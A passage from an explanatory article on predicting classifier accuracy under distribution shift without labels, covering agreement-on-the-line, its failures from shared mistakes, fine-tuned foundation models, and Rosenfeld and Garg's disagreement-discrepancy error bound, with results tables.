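Baek and colleagues describe the error as at most 2 percentage points wherever the plotted points follow a line. CIFAR-10.2 is an exception, because its agreement points follow a line almost perfectly but the slope differs significantly from that of the accuracy line. A good linear fit therefore does not guarantee a small error. They also write that the method beats earlier ones even where the line fails, but on iWildCam the network's average confidence predicted accuracy slightly better, with an error of 4.46 percentage points. The poor results for raw agreement do not directly test the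 result by Jiang and colleagues, because that result concerns networks from a single training procedure and these collections mix many architectures.

The method can use snapshots saved during a single training run instead of many separately trained networks. Its average error with snapshots was 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNetV2, somewhat worse than with separate networks.

Mistakes that all the networks share can make the method's predictions wrong without making the agreement points scatter. Suppose that 90% of the new photographs resemble the familiar ones and 10% show hairless cats that every network calls dogs. The accuracy of a network that was 95% accurate on the familiar photographs drops to 0.9 × 95% = 85.5%. Two networks that used to agree on 95% of photographs now agree on 0.9 × 95% + 10% = 95.5%. The agreement line would therefore predict a slight improvement in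 accuracy, and for a group of similarly accurate networks, the line would still look almost straight.

### Fine-tuned models and newer tests

Shared mistakes are a particular concern for foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then fine-tune for a task. Networks fine-tuned from the same model start with the same weights, which may change little during fine-tuning. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares three ways to make the networks differ: starting each with its own random last layer, showing each the training examples in a different order, or training each on its own random tenth of the examples.

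Only random last layers reliably produced an agreement line that matched the accuracy line. With the other two methods, the networks agreed almost as often on new data as on familiar data, so the agreement line would overestimate accuracy. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true score.

| What differed | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Sentence pairs (SNLI) |
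|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random last layer | 14.64 | 6.34 | 3.48 | 11.70 |
| Order of examples | 37.01 | 10.30 | 9.59 | 15.40 |
| Subset of examples | 35.85 | 16.21 | 13.94 | 15.50 |

In the CIFAR-10 test, only the last layer was trainable, on top of fixed image features. The differences between such layers fade with long training, as they do between heads on a shared trunk, so the method probably benefits from stopping early. Even its best result there is not very precise, since a relative error of 14.64% is about 7 percentage points for a network with 50% accuracy.

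Users can also combine different foundation models fine-tuned for the same task. On language tasks, models pretrained on different text followed a common line for both accuracy and agreement. Combining models is less safe for images, because earlier studies found that models pretrained on different image collections can differ in accuracy on shifted data even when they are equally accurate on familiar data.

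How well these methods work also depends on the test data. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten ways of predicting performance, including agreement-on-the-line, on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. It measured whether each method's scores ranked performance correctly, which is easier than estimating the accuracy itself. Most of the methods did well on artificial corruptions such as blur, which earlier papers had relied on heavily, but they generally failed on natural shifts such as new camera locations or backgrounds.

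*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that agreement among similar networks can rise under shift while their predictions are consistently wrong, as in the example with the hairless cats. Its method therefore also uses predictions from a foundation model, adjusting them towards those of the network under test to put the two on a common scale. The paper reports that this generally beats existing methods. A foundation model that has seen hairless cats could reveal the shared mistake, as long as the adjustment does not remove the difference between the two models' predictions.

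Graph networks raise further problems. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) notes that researchers developed disagreement estimates mainly for separate images and texts. In a graph, a shift in one node's features also affects the predictions for its neighbours, and how often neighbours share a label can change too. The paper proposes accounting for this local similarity when interpreting disagreement, but leaves this for future work.

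### Training a second classifier to disagree

Ordinary training produces disagreement only by chance. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, instead train a second classifier, called the critic, to disagree with the first as much as possible on the new data while agreeing with it on the familiar data. They use the critic to calculate an upper bound on the first classifier's error.

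For any second classifier, the disagreement discrepancy is its rate of disagreement with the first on new data minus the rate on familiar data. If the second classifier always gave the correct label, disagreement with it would be error, so the discrepancy would be exactly the increase in error. Nobody has that classifier. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large, which gives

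new error ≤ familiar error + critic's discrepancy + allowance for sampling

Suppose the first classifier is wrong on 5% of familiar images, and the critic disagrees with it on 4% of familiar images and 30% of new ones. The upper bound on the classifier's error on new images is then 5% + (30% − 4%) = 31%, before the allowance. For the bound to hold with 99% probability, the allowance is 3.4 percentage points with 10,000 images of each kind. With only 68 new images, as in some of the tests, it rises to about 19 points.

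A critic that could compute any function would disagree with every prediction on the new data, and the bound would be useless. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore allow only linear functions of the first network's features or class scores. On familiar images, they train the critic with ordinary log loss to reproduce the first classifier's labels. On new images, it pays a loss proportional to

log(1 + exp(score of the first classifier's label − average score of the other labels))

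Lowering this loss pushes the critic's score for that label below the average of its scores for the other labels. Earlier losses for the same purpose could become very small while the two classifiers still mostly agreed.

The method can expose a mistake that all the members of an ensemble share. If the first network's features record bare skin, which no training photograph shows, the critic can give bare skin a large weight in favour of "cat" without changing any prediction for furry animals. In the example where 10% of the new photographs show hairless cats, the critic disagrees on that 10%. The bound is then 5% + 10% = 15%, and the true error is 14.5%. But if the features do not record bare skin, the critic cannot separate hairless cats from dogs. The bound could then stay near 5%, and the assumption would be false.

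Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets with many kinds of distribution shift. The table leaves out networks trained to hide the difference between familiar and new data.

| Method | Average error of the estimate (points) | Cases where the true error was within the estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12.2 |
| Thresholded confidence | 6.7 | 30.0 |
| Critic using features | 28.1 | 100 |
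| Critic using class scores | 15.0 | 98.9 |
| Critic using class scores, no sampling allowance | 8.3 | 75.6 |

The confidence methods come closer on average, but they usually underestimate the error. The critic's bound almost always holds, but even the tighter version is about 15 percentage points too high. For a network that is wrong 20% of the time, a typical bound would be about 35%. That may be enough to rule out a very high error rate, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two similar networks.

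The word "almost" in the paper's title refers to the assumption. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, so a user cannot confirm it without labels. Kirsch and Gal's circularity objection applies here to some extent too, but this assumption makes it easier to predict when the method will fail. Some training methods deliberately remove features that distinguish new data from familiar data, which are the features a critic needs. As expected, the bound from class scores held in only 75% of cases for networks trained this way, though the looser bound from features still held in all of them.

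*ODD* (2025) tries to tighten the bound by changing the critic's task where the new and familiar data overlap. The original method rewards disagreement on every new image, even those that look like familiar ones, where there is little reason to expect a different label. *ODD* accounts for the overlap when choosing the critic and still rewards disagreement on unfamiliar inputs. On artificial data with two features, its bound came closer to the true accuracy than the original method's did, and the advantage grew as the overlap increased.
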